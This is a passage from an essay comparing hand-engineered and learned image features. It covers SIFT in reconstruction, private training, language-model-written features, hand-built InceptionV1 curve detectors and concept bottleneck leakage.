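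People may be able to describe a pattern they cannot see. Nobody can see the 128 numbers of a SIFT descriptor in a photograph, but people can read Lowe's formula for them. A program can also amplify a faint pattern until people can study it. The strong reading requires features for which no account would let a person predict what the network does. Ilyas and colleagues showed that useful patterns can be invisible, but they did not test whether anyone could describe them.

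Features without a name raise a similar difficulty. A neuron may match no word in any language and still be a weighted sum of 80 simpler patterns, each of which a person could describe. Its description would be a list of those patterns and their weights. If a person can use the list to predict the neuron's response, the neuron belongs with the features that were merely too numerous to write. If the list is too long to use, the feature is beyond description because it has too many parts, and the "too many features" explanation starts to support the strong reading as well.

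## Where the gap is small, and features written by AI

In some areas, hand-engineered features have kept up with learned ones. SIFT is still competitive in 3D reconstruction, and for a time fixed filters beat learned ones when training had to protect people's privacy. Language models can now write hundreds of features, which makes it possible to test whether the older systems fell short mainly because people could write so few.

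### SIFT in 3D reconstruction

Structure from motion takes ordinary photographs of a place and works out where each camera stood and what the place looks like in three dimensions:

1. Find keypoints in every photograph and compute a descriptor for each.
2. Match descriptors between pairs of photographs.
3. Estimate from the matches how the two cameras stood relative to each other, and drop matches that don't fit.
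4. Combine the pairs, compute where each matched point lies in space, and adjust all the cameras and points together until they agree with the photographs as closely as possible.

SIFT does the first step. By 2017 several teams had trained replacements for its descriptor, most of them neural networks, and reported that these were clearly better at telling matching patches from non-matching ones. *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features* (Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues, 2017) compares four learned descriptors, SIFT and two improved versions of SIFT in the same reconstruction program. The learned descriptors typically found more of the true matches than plain SIFT, but a larger share of their matches was wrong, and they performed about as well as plain SIFT in reconstruction.

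DSP-SIFT, a hand-designed variant that combines gradients from patches of several sizes, performed best overall. It placed the most photographs in four of the six large collections. One of these collections had 1,344 Internet pictures, many of them unrelated to the target building. DSP-SIFT placed 476 of them, SIFT placed 440, and the learned descriptors placed between 377 and 455. On a set of 11 photographs of a fountain, all seven methods placed every camera with an average error of 2 millimetres, so the set was too easy to separate them.

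Better matching helps reconstruction less than one might expect, because step 3 removes many wrong matches and extra matches add little where there are already enough. Reconstruction also depends on the exact position of each keypoint, and LIFT, the only learned method in the comparison that chose its own keypoints, had the largest position errors on every collection. LIFT failed almost completely on rotated photographs because its training pictures were mostly upright. SIFT doesn't need rotated examples, because its formula allows for rotation.

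Csurka, Humenberger and Dance came to a similar conclusion in a later survey of local features. Learned features scored highest at matching, but SIFT did at least as well in reconstruction and in working out where a photograph was taken. Tuning complicates such comparisons. Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020), in *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, built a benchmark that scores the final camera positions rather than the matches. In their opening example, SIFT with a carefully tuned program for rejecting bad matches does much better than a rival set-up. One example can't rank the features, but it shows that the rest of the system can matter more than the choice of feature.

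Learned methods have improved a lot since then. *Feature-Optimized Vision for Adaptive 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2026) still calls local features a foundation of reconstruction, but says that learned features and matchers have changed the quality systems can reach. Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis*, tested both approaches on 25 scenes with camera positions known to the millimetre. COLMAP, a standard reconstruction program, uses SIFT by default. SuperPoint is a network that finds and describes keypoints, LightGlue is a learned matcher, and VGGT-Ω is a network that outputs camera positions directly from the photographs.

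| System | Cameras within 1° and 5 cm | Cameras within 5° and 10 cm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard COLMAP | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 seconds |
| COLMAP with SuperPoint and LightGlue | 57.7% | 73.2% | 199 seconds |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2 seconds |

Much of the 20-point lead in the first column must come from COLMAP's own extraction and matching rather than from SIFT's formula. When Meza and colleagues put another implementation of SIFT through the same matching pipeline as the learned features, it did worse than the best of them. The photographs were also favourable, with steady lighting, plenty of overlap and no abrupt changes of viewpoint. Learned features could work with fewer keypoints, often only 512 per image.

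The best results came from combining the two approaches. Meza and colleagues used a network's quick estimate to decide which photographs to match, then refined the camera positions with local features and step 4 of the older method. On nearly all nine scenes in one collection, this gave more accurate pictures from new viewpoints than standard COLMAP did, usually in less time.

### Training with privacy noise

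A trained network can leak information about the individual pictures it learned from, which is a problem if they are, say, medical scans. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such leaks. A training procedure *A* satisfies it if, for any two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible finished models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

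Here *δ* is tiny, typically 0.00001, and a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. If we ignore *δ*, one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1 when *ε* is 0.1 and about 20 when *ε* is 3.

The usual way to meet this limit is to change each training step. The program computes how each picture in a random batch would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages the changes and adds random noise. More noise gives more privacy but makes learning harder.

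Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, tried this with scattering features, whose wavelet filters come from a formula. The formula does not depend on the training pictures, so it reveals nothing about them. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, a linear classifier on these features got 67.0% right with a privacy guarantee of *ε* = 3. The best earlier network trained from pixels got 66.2% with a much weaker guarantee of *ε* = 7.53. A small network on top of the scattering features reached 69.3%. Without the noise added for privacy, the linear classifier got 71.1%, only about 4 points higher.

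The linear classifier had more weights to train than the network, so in theory privacy should have reduced its accuracy more. Tramèr and Boneh's explanation is that the noise added for privacy forces training to take small steps, and with small steps a classifier on good fixed features improves much faster than a network that also has to learn its features.

They also tested two ways to reverse the result. The first was to add more private data, and a network trained from pixels needed about ten times as much to overtake the fixed features. The second was to learn features from public images, which need no privacy protection. With features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 92.7% at *ε* = 2, more than 20 points above the best result with scattering. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) also found learned features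 more effective than scattering in private training. The noise had made good features hard to learn, but a classifier could still make good use of features learned elsewhere.

In both reconstruction and private training, the designed features encode general facts about images that people understood well enough to put in a formula, such as the fact that an object stays the same when the camera turns or the light changes a little. Reconstruction needs little more, because the program only has to recognise the same point again. In private training, knowing more about each class would help a lot, but the noise keeps a network from learning it.

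### A benchmark that hides the gap

A small gap can also mean that a test does not distinguish good features from bad ones. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from microscopy. The benchmark RxRx3-core contains images of cells from experiments that each disturb one gene. A program turns the images for each of 736 genes into a list of numbers and ranks all gene pairs by how similar their lists are. The score is the share of pairs with a known functional link that rank in the top 5%, so guessing would score about 0.05.

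| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| Average, spread and skewness of the pixel values in each channel | 0.16 |
| CellProfiler, a set of hand-engineered cell measurements | 0.17 |
| A network with random weights | 0.19 |
| OpenPhenom, a network trained on cell images | 0.20 |

The scores vary by 0.01 to 0.02 between subsets of the data. An untrained network does just as well as CellProfiler and OpenPhenom, and three statistics per channel that ignore where anything is in the picture do nearly as well. The small gap between CellProfiler and OpenPhenom therefore doesn't show that experts described cells almost as well as a network could. Trained and untrained networks of the same design also ranked the gene pairs in much the same order, so they were probably relying on the same simple signal.

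Even on this benchmark, two larger networks trained on big private collections of cell images scored about 1.5 times as high as the other methods. One of the researchers works for the company that built these networks. On another benchmark, where the task is to find cells treated with the same chemical compound, trained networks consistently beat both untrained networks and pixel statistics. Some compounds were easy for every method, but only trained networks could reliably pick out others. Untrained networks did badly on ImageNet.

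### A language model as feature designer

If designed features fell behind mainly because experts took so long to write each one, a faster author should close much of the gap. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, let a language model write the features. Each feature is a Python function that takes an image and returns a number. A decision tree then classifies the image by comparing features with thresholds, one at a time. The group of images at the end of a branch is called a leaf.

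Their more successful method on images, D-ID3, writes features while it builds the tree:

1. Start with a single leaf that holds all the training images.
2. Pick the leaf that accounts for the most mistakes.
3. Tell the language model which questions led to that leaf and which classes are mixed together there, and ask for new features that would separate them.
4. Try these features, and any candidates written for earlier questions on the same branch, with different thresholds. Keep the feature and threshold that leave the two new groups as unmixed as possible.
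5. Split the leaf in two and go back to step 2, up to 1,000 times.

A common measure of mixing is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where *p* is the share of the group that belongs to class *c*. Suppose a leaf holds 50 handwritten fives and 50 eights, which gives an entropy of 1. For a leaf made up mostly of these two digits, the model proposed counting the loose ends of the pen stroke, since a five has ends and an eight is made of closed loops. If this feature put 45 fives and 5 eights in one group and the reverse in the other, the entropy of each would be 0.47.

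After the tree is finished, Poesia and Sampaio train a random forest on its features. The forest combines the answers of 500 decision trees, each trained slightly differently. They tested the forest on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of images of clothes. The last row of the table gives the accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh reported for scattering without privacy noise.

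| Features and classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, random forest | 95.6% | 88.3% |
| Features by GPT-4o mini, random forest | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Features by GPT-5 mini, random forest | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| EfficientNetV2, the best network tested | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| Scattering, linear classifier | 99.3% | 91.5% |

A forest that looks at single pixels already comes close to the network. The features written by GPT-5 mini come closer, but they close only about 40% of the remaining gap on MNIST and 8% on Fashion-MNIST. Those written by GPT-4o mini did worse than no features at all. Poesia and Sampaio themselves describe the two datasets as little more than sanity checks.

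The result looks weaker still when compared with scattering, a single formula written by people, which did better than up to 1,000 AI-written functions and slightly better than the network. Scattering produces almost 4,000 numbers for each of these small images, so the comparison isn't exact. But both image collections are evidently so easy that we can't learn much from them about the accuracy gap on ordinary photographs.

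The experiment also put the language model at a disadvantage. It was given only the class names and no training images, so it had no examples of how a shirt differs from a coat in a tiny grey picture. Each function it wrote uses only the pixels and not the results of other functions, whereas a main strength of deep networks is that their layers build on earlier ones. The improvement from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini suggests that results depend on how capable the model writing the functions is, and both are small models. Poor results under these conditions don't show that code can't describe what networks compute.

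The same method did much better in chess, where it had to predict each side's chance of winning. When a forest was given only the piece on each square, its predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with those of a strong chess program. With AI-written features, the correlation rose to 0.81, about the same as for a network trained on 250 times as many positions. Chess players have already named and written about many of the things that matter, such as the value of the pieces and how close a pawn is to promotion, and the language model could turn those ideas into code, but nothing comparable has been written about the pixels in a picture of a coat.

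However, the gap returned with more data. Trained on about 50 million positions, the network picked the chess program's preferred move 30% of the time, while the best forest managed 34% with 200,000. A network of the same design reached 58.5% with 500 million positions, but the forests had reached a performance ceiling and gained almost nothing from positions beyond the first 200,000.

### Forty scars

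Medicine often has too few pictures to train a network well, so written knowledge might be more useful there. In *When LLMs Analyze Scars*, Wang and Ye (2026) had GPT-4 write measurements to tell keloids, scars that grow beyond the original wound, from hypertrophic scars, which stay within it. A surgeon helped design the instructions, based on the scales doctors use to assess scars. One measurement compares the redness of the scar with nearby healthy skin. Another divides the scar's area by the area of the smallest shape without dents that encloses it, which gives a lower number for a scar with an irregular outline.

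A random forest on these GPT-4 features was right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for conventional hand-engineered features and 61% for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on scars. But features that Wang and Ye label "random" reached 69%, and with only 40 photographs in the study, that 4-point difference is fewer than two photographs. Accuracy also varied greatly with the choice of test photographs, with a standard deviation of 19 points for the GPT-4 features. The study gives some reason to think that a network is a poor choice with so little data, but hardly any reason to think that the medical content of the features helped.

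### Games without a network

A coding agent can also revise its work after seeing it fail, whereas D-ID3 revises only by adding features. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex to write programs that play video games without a neural network. Codex ran each program, studied its logs and videos, edited the code and tested it again.

In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, an early version of the program got stuck at 387 points. It returned every ball, but in a loop that hit no more bricks. Codex added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim after a long time without scoring, which raised the score to 507. Further rules raised it to 864, the maximum. Results across 57 Atari games were uneven, but after a million steps of play the median score was far above that of a standard method for training networks. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration,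 the program scored 400 points by playing back 86 fixed moves, mostly without reacting to the screen.

Weng argues that handwritten rules used to fail because maintaining them took too much human work. Each new rule fixed one case and broke another, until nobody dared to change anything. On this view, much of the limit on older rule-based systems came from the labour they required, which agents can now do.

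Weng does not extend this to recognising photographs, and "cannot imagine" an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a network. This is a judgement based on what is known today, which Weng did not test. Breakout requires very little visual processing. Codex first read the ball's position from the game's memory, and when it later switched to the screen, it could find the ball by its colour. There is no such shortcut for recognising a terrier in a photograph.

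If an agent did write such a program, the past results of hand-engineered features would look much more like evidence of a labour shortage than of a limit on what anyone can write down. But the argument is about what people can describe, so it would still matter whether anyone could follow the program.

### Whether 50,000 lines of code are a description

This question already arises with the AI-written features. One of Poesia and Sampaio's chess models uses up to 50,000 lines of code to compute its features. Reading 50,000 lines at ten lines a minute would take more than 80 hours.

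Each function is usually easy to understand on its own. The one that counts loose ends has 30 lines and a short explanation of its purpose. It is a legible description because a reader can check that the code matches the explanation and can work out the result for a new digit by hand. The check is worth doing because a language model wrote both the code and the explanation.

The forest that uses the functions is much harder to follow. It has 500 trees, each with up to 50 comparisons on a branch, so one answer can depend on as many as 25,000 comparisons. A person who understood every function would still have to run the program to learn how it classifies an unfamiliar picture. Viola and Jones's face detector had the same problem on a smaller scale.

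A program's legibility depends on how many parts a person has to consider at once, not on length alone. Programmers maintain much longer programs and rarely need to read all of the code to answer a question about it. Weng argues that a well-organised program of 500 lines can be easier to maintain than one of 80 lines in which every line affects every other. The functions do well by this standard, since none depends on another. But the trees combine them, so the effect of one feature depends on the results of the tests before it.

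A reader can still get useful partial answers. Poesia and Sampaio trained a forest to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which the background usually matched the bird. It got every land bird right against a background of land, but only 84% against water. They calculated how much each feature contributed to one of the mistakes. According to their written explanations, two of the top three features measured signs of vegetation, so the forest was judging the bird partly by its surroundings. It made little use of other features that were meant to measure the bird itself.

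Finding this out would have taken more work with an ordinary network, because its features come without explanations. But knowing that the forest uses vegetation as a cue does not let anyone predict its answers. It still classified most of the land birds on water correctly, and a reader could not tell in advance which ones it would get wrong.

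## Rebuilding curve detectors by hand

The clearest case of people rebuilding part of a vision network by hand is the imitation of InceptionV1's curve detectors, ten neurons in the fifth layer. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how these neurons detect curves, then wrote their own version.

### What the neurons respond to

A curve detector is a neuron that gives a high output when its patch of the image contains an arc with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation. InceptionV1 was trained only to name objects, so nothing required it to develop such neurons.

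The team first had to check that the neurons detect curves, which took months instead of the week they expected. One neuron, for example, responded strongly to many pictures of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. A researcher sorted more than 800 pictures by eye, without seeing the neuron's output, into good curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the other way and pictures with no curve. The neuron's output separated these groups well, and some pictures in the last group turned out to contain faint curves the researcher had missed.

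The team also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised the output to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded them into arcs.

"Curve detector" still didn't fully describe the neurons. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift their output by several standard deviations. The neurons also responded more strongly when short lines stuck out from the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. The team had several possible explanations for this but didn't clearly favour any of them.

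### From edges to curves

The network builds its curve detectors in stages:

1. Neurons in the first two layers respond to an edge at a particular angle. Most of them are Gabor filters, small striped patterns of positive and negative weights.
2. The next layer combines edges into short lines.
3. The fourth layer combines lines into early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.
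4. The fifth layer combines lines and early curves into the ten curve detectors.

At each stage, a neuron has positive weights for smaller pieces that lie along the shape it detects and match its direction at that spot. Olah and colleagues show this for the last stage, where a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one. If both respond most to the same angle, the positive weights trace a curve. If the early detector responds most to the opposite angle, the weights along that curve are negative.

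A simplified arch detector shows why this works. It checks three positions and adds 1 for each short line in the expected direction: rising on the left, flat at the top and falling on the right. It subtracts 1 wherever an early curve detector finds a piece that bends the wrong way. An arch scores 3, and a flat line through the top scores 1. A cup-shaped curve with its lowest point at the top position also has a flat piece there, but that piece bends the wrong way, so the curve scores 1 − 1 = 0. The real neurons likewise respond weakly to straight edges and not to curves facing the opposite way.

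Colour reaches the detectors by a separate route. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that line detectors have positive weights for a change of colour across the line, whatever the two colours are, and negative weights for a change of colour along it.

### One pattern at many angles

Nobody has to describe the ten curve detectors separately, because they are roughly rotated copies of one another. The weights that connect them to earlier neurons rotate too. If *W* stands for the weights from neuron *a* to neuron *b*, and *T* replaces each neuron with its rotated copy, then

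$$W_{a\to b}\approx W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

once the grid of weights has been turned by the same angle. This property is called equivariance.

Suppose ten early curve detectors each connect to ten later ones through a grid of 25 weights, for 100 grids and 2,500 weights in total. If the symmetry were exact, only the angle between the two detectors would matter, so ten grids, or 250 numbers, would describe all the connections. Other symmetries can multiply this reduction. Colour detectors, for example, come in different hues as well as different angles. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah estimated that equivariance simplifies circuits in the early layers by up to 50 times. At that rate, the roughly 50,000 weights in the curve circuit would shrink to about 1,000 numbers, most of which follow the rule about pieces lying along a shape.

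People who designed features by hand used the same shortcut. For instance, a scattering network rotates one formula to get wavelets in eight directions. But in InceptionV1 the symmetry is only approximate. Olah and colleagues warn that some families have missing members and that one neuron may be connected slightly differently from the others, so a description that treats them as exact copies can be incomplete.

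The saving also gets smaller deeper in the network. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more common, and a mirrored pair can at best halve the description. One such pair handles dog heads. Over several layers, the network keeps separate detectors for heads facing left and right, with negative weights between the two sides, and then combines them into a detector for heads facing either way. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, Olah reports that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This supports the description of what the detector is for, but removing a neuron takes much less knowledge than writing one.

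### Writing the weights

The team did write the neurons for the curve detectors. Their replacement has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and according to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights. Olah built the first version without looking at the original weights, which software engineers call a clean-room reimplementation, so that the match could not come from copying. The team did not have to invent the algorithm, because they already knew it from studying InceptionV1.

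Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks the same drawn curves, and report that the handwritten neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and angles. The philosopher Marcin Rabiza takes this match as evidence that the team had correctly identified how the circuit is organised (*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, 2024). The match shows that the team's algorithm can detect curves, but a different method could also have passed the test, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm comes mainly from its weights.

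The drawings also tested only what the team had set out to reproduce. The original neurons find curves in photographs whatever the colour, brightness or texture, while the handwritten ones work in greyscale and are much less robust to colour and texture. The team had already traced how changes of colour feed into line detectors, and that circuit has the same rotational symmetry as the rest, so leaving colour out doesn't show that people couldn't describe it. It is less clear how much extra description texture would need.

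### Inside the full network

As a harder test, the team ran a preliminary experiment that put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 to see whether it still classified photographs correctly. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reports in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) that setting the curve neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the handwritten version recovered half of the loss. Neel Nanda writes in his list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, that the replacement "(mostly)" restored the original performance. Christiano's account is more specific, so half is the safer figure.

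Christiano thought the effect was unlikely to be entirely noise, but warned that the sample was so small that the true effect could be much larger or smaller. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, for example, half of a 3.3-point drop would be only 16 or 17 photographs.

He also pointed out that recovering half might be easy. If a network performs very badly when a neuron is silenced, then a replacement that gets only the rough statistics right could undo much of the damage. This is a smaller worry for curve detectors than for many other neurons, because the one the team studied most closely already outputs zero about 89% of the time, so zero is its normal output. But the experiment would be more convincing if it had included a crude replacement for comparison, such as neurons that respond to any strong edge.

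Christiano saw several ways to improve the result. The team had put little effort into the experiment, and adding colour was an obvious improvement. They had also made the task harder by using InceptionV1's exact architecture and setting each weight by hand. He suggested replacing a neuron with any function of earlier neurons that is efficient and that people understand, then studying where its output differs from the original. Repeated corrections could improve the match but would make it harder to tell whether the researchers had understood the neuron or merely fitted it.

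Nanda's list still included colour and writing other circuits by hand. The success with curves may not carry over to those circuits. Christiano suspected that curve detectors are among the easiest parts to replace, and that a neuron picked at random would be much harder. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and the team had chosen ten that have a familiar geometric meaning, are close to the input and are rotated copies of one another.

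### Curve detectors hidden among the neurons

The original study found gaps between the angles that the ten neurons cover. Other neurons, called double curve detectors, partly explain these gaps because they respond to curves at two very different angles.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. In the fifth layer, some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron detected. The network represented these curves through combinations of neurons, so studying one neuron at a time could not find them.

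One double curve detector split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a weaker double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an error in the autoencoder's output, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the ordinary ones strengthened.

So some of the irregularity in the earlier description came from treating neurons as the parts to describe. With the new features, the family has fewer gaps and at least one fewer odd member, which should make it easier to describe. If the new detectors work like the old ones, the same algorithm can handle them with more angles. But Gorton did not write weights for them, and calls the work a very early report based on examples rather than a systematic survey.

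### Rebuilding with learned features

A later project covers whole networks, but its parts are learned in training. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and pass information between them at each layer. Every patch has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on these lists in three models, then labelled 6,600 of the resulting features by hand.

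The second layer of one model contains a family of curve detectors. Each responds to a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle, so the same kind of family appears in a very different type of network. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, and others to a vanishing point, where parallel lines seem to meet.

To explain one classification, the program selects the features in each layer that most affect the score of the chosen class. It sets the others to their median values and calculates

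$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the score of the class relative to the average class, *G* is the model with all its features, *C* keeps only the selected ones and ∅ keeps none. If the score is 10 with all the features, 2 with none and 9 with the selected ones, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 87.5%. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, faithfulness averaged over selections of different sizes was 94% for a standard vision transformer and 85% and 82% for the two other models. For features picked at random, faithfulness was about 30% or less.

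These percentages are much higher than the half that the handwritten curve detectors recovered, but the two tests measure different things. In the transformer study, the trained model and the autoencoders still compute the features, and people only label them. A reader can learn from the result that a feature for animal foreheads contributed to an answer, but not how to find a forehead in the pixels. For the handwritten curve detectors, people specified every step, starting from the pixels.

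## How much passes through concepts people can name

In the vision transformer study, researchers named features that training had already produced. A concept bottleneck model instead starts with named concepts and bases its final decision only on them. If such a model classifies almost as well as an unrestricted network, the named concepts would seem to contain almost all the information the task needs.

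In 2009, researchers tried classifying faces and animals by first predicting concepts people can name, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook these early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea using neural networks. Its model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns an image *x* into a score for each concept on a fixed list, and the second, *f*, turns the scores into a label, so the full model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). People have to label the training images with the concepts as well as the final answer. One of the two tests used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

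Suppose *f* multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the products. For the red-winged blackbird, the weights are 3 for "red on the wing", 2 for "black breast" and −1 for "curved beak". For the American crow, they are −3, 3 and 0. A photograph gets concept scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The blackbird's total is 2.7 + 1.6 − 0.1 = 4.2 and the crow's is −2.7 + 2.4 = −0.3, so the model outputs "blackbird". A birdwatcher who notices that the red is a leaf in front of the bird can set the first score to 0. The totals become 1.5 and 2.4, and the output changes to "crow".

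Koh and colleagues compare this with hand-engineered features. People wrote the measurements used in the HOG detector, and training fitted what those measurements implied about pedestrians. In a concept bottleneck, people choose which concepts to measure, but the model learns how to measure them from the pixels. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the named concepts are enough to make the decision, since nobody would have written down how to recognise a concept such as a bird's black breast.

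### What the bottleneck costs

When Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately, with *f* learning from the correct attributes, the model named 76.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for an unrestricted network. Training both parts together raised this to 80.1%. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, a bottleneck with only ten concepts was slightly more accurate than an unrestricted network. Radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade, so the list probably left out little that mattered.

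Labelling attributes by hand is slow, so many newer versions get the concepts from a language model instead. A vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, then scores how well each picture matches each concept. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used concepts from GPT-3 in this way, and also trained the final classifier to imitate the outputs of an unrestricted one.

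De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, took their concepts from a trained network. A sparse autoencoder split the network's activity into features, and GPT-4.1 named each one from pictures that strongly activated it. GPT-4.1 then labeled up to 1,000 pictures for whether the concept was present, and they trained a new bottleneck on those labels. They kept explanations short by requiring that five concepts, on average, account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

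| Where the concepts came from | Test | Bottleneck | Unrestricted | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, parts trained separately (2020) | Birds | 76.0% | 82.5% | 6.5 |
| People, parts trained together (2020) | Birds | 80.1% | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, five per decision (2023 design) | ImageNet | 62.2% | 76.2% | 14.0 |
| The network's own features, five per decision (2026) | ImageNet | 72.2% | 76.2% | 4.0 |
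| The network's own features, five per decision (2026) | Birds | 73.7% | 76.7% | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, no fixed limit, ResNet-50 (2026) | 100 ImageNet classes | 90.1% | 91.3% | 1.2 |
| GPT-3, no fixed limit, a stronger network (2026) | 100 ImageNet classes | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3, no fixed limit, ResNet-50 (2026) | 365 kinds of scene | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |

De Santis and colleagues tested the 2023 design under their own limit of five concepts, and it lost 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet compared with the unrestricted network. When they replaced its concepts with the network's own features and its labelling method with their own, the loss fell to 4 points. The unrestricted network was the same in both cases, so the loss depends heavily on how good the list of concepts is.

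### Information that the names leave out

A small loss in accuracy is informative only if each concept score carries no more information than its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a simple case where the scores carried much more. They trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, with every 4 and 5 removed, to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It should have done no better than guessing, at 50%, but it got 69% right.

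This was possible because the scores were soft, meaning they could take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first network gives most 3s a score of 0.02 for "is a 4" and most 8s a score of 0.04. Both scores indicate that the digit is not a 4, but a threshold of 0.03 separates the odd digit from the even one. Researchers call this leakage, and it happened here even though nobody had trained the first network to tell odd from even.

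*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition. A concept score leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

Here *Y* is the final label, *C* is the correct value of the concept and *Ĉ* is the model's score for it. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the digit example, the right-hand side is zero, because a concept that is always "no" gives no information about whether a digit is odd. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the score for the wing may partly reveal the shape of the beak.

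Leakage can be large when a concept is missing from the list. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had scores for only two of them. Those two determine the label when they agree, which is half the time; otherwise it depends on the third. The researchers measured the probability that a random "yes" example gets a higher final score than a random "no" example, counting ties as half. A classifier given the correct values of the two concepts reached 0.875, the highest possible from those values alone. A bottleneck model whose parts were trained together reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have contained information about the third concept.

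The obvious remedy is to use hard concepts, rounding every score to yes or no before it reaches the classifier. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this worked on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the label, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about handwritten digits, because answers that each carry little information can together narrow down the picture.

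Leakage also makes corrections like the birdwatcher's less effective. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports that training the classifier on soft scores improves its labels but makes the concepts less accurate and harder for people to correct.

### What the bird attributes can support

One way to measure leakage is to train one classifier on the correct concepts and another on the model's scores (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025). If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain information that the correct concepts don't. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for birds in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

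Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird attributes by majority vote, so every picture of a species got the same 112 answers, even about parts the picture didn't show. The original answers for individual pictures agree with the majority answers only about 82% of the time. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original answers, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while bottleneck models commonly score above 70%.

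The 37.5% figure is not a strict limit. Only one online worker labelled each picture, and workers sometimes made mistakes. Yes-or-no labels also can't record how curved a beak is, as a soft score can. The list was also shortened from the 312 attributes that workers originally labelled. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 47.4% with all 312, which is still far below 70%.

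Rounding the concept scores barely reduced the excess. A simple classifier using the scores of a standard bottleneck trained on the majority-vote answers got 69.0% of birds right with soft scores and 68.5% with rounded ones. Each species has its own list of majority-vote answers, so a network that recognises the species by any means can produce the matching list, and the list then identifies the species. When the bottleneck instead learned from the answers for individual pictures, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

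To find the source of the extra information, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture could affect each concept score. A classifier using the scores from an ordinary ResNet-50 identified 72% of birds correctly. Its accuracy fell to 43% with a BagNet, where each score depended on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 16% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Part of this drop came from losing legitimate evidence, since the accuracy of the concept scores also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% with the larger patches and 76.2% with the smaller ones.

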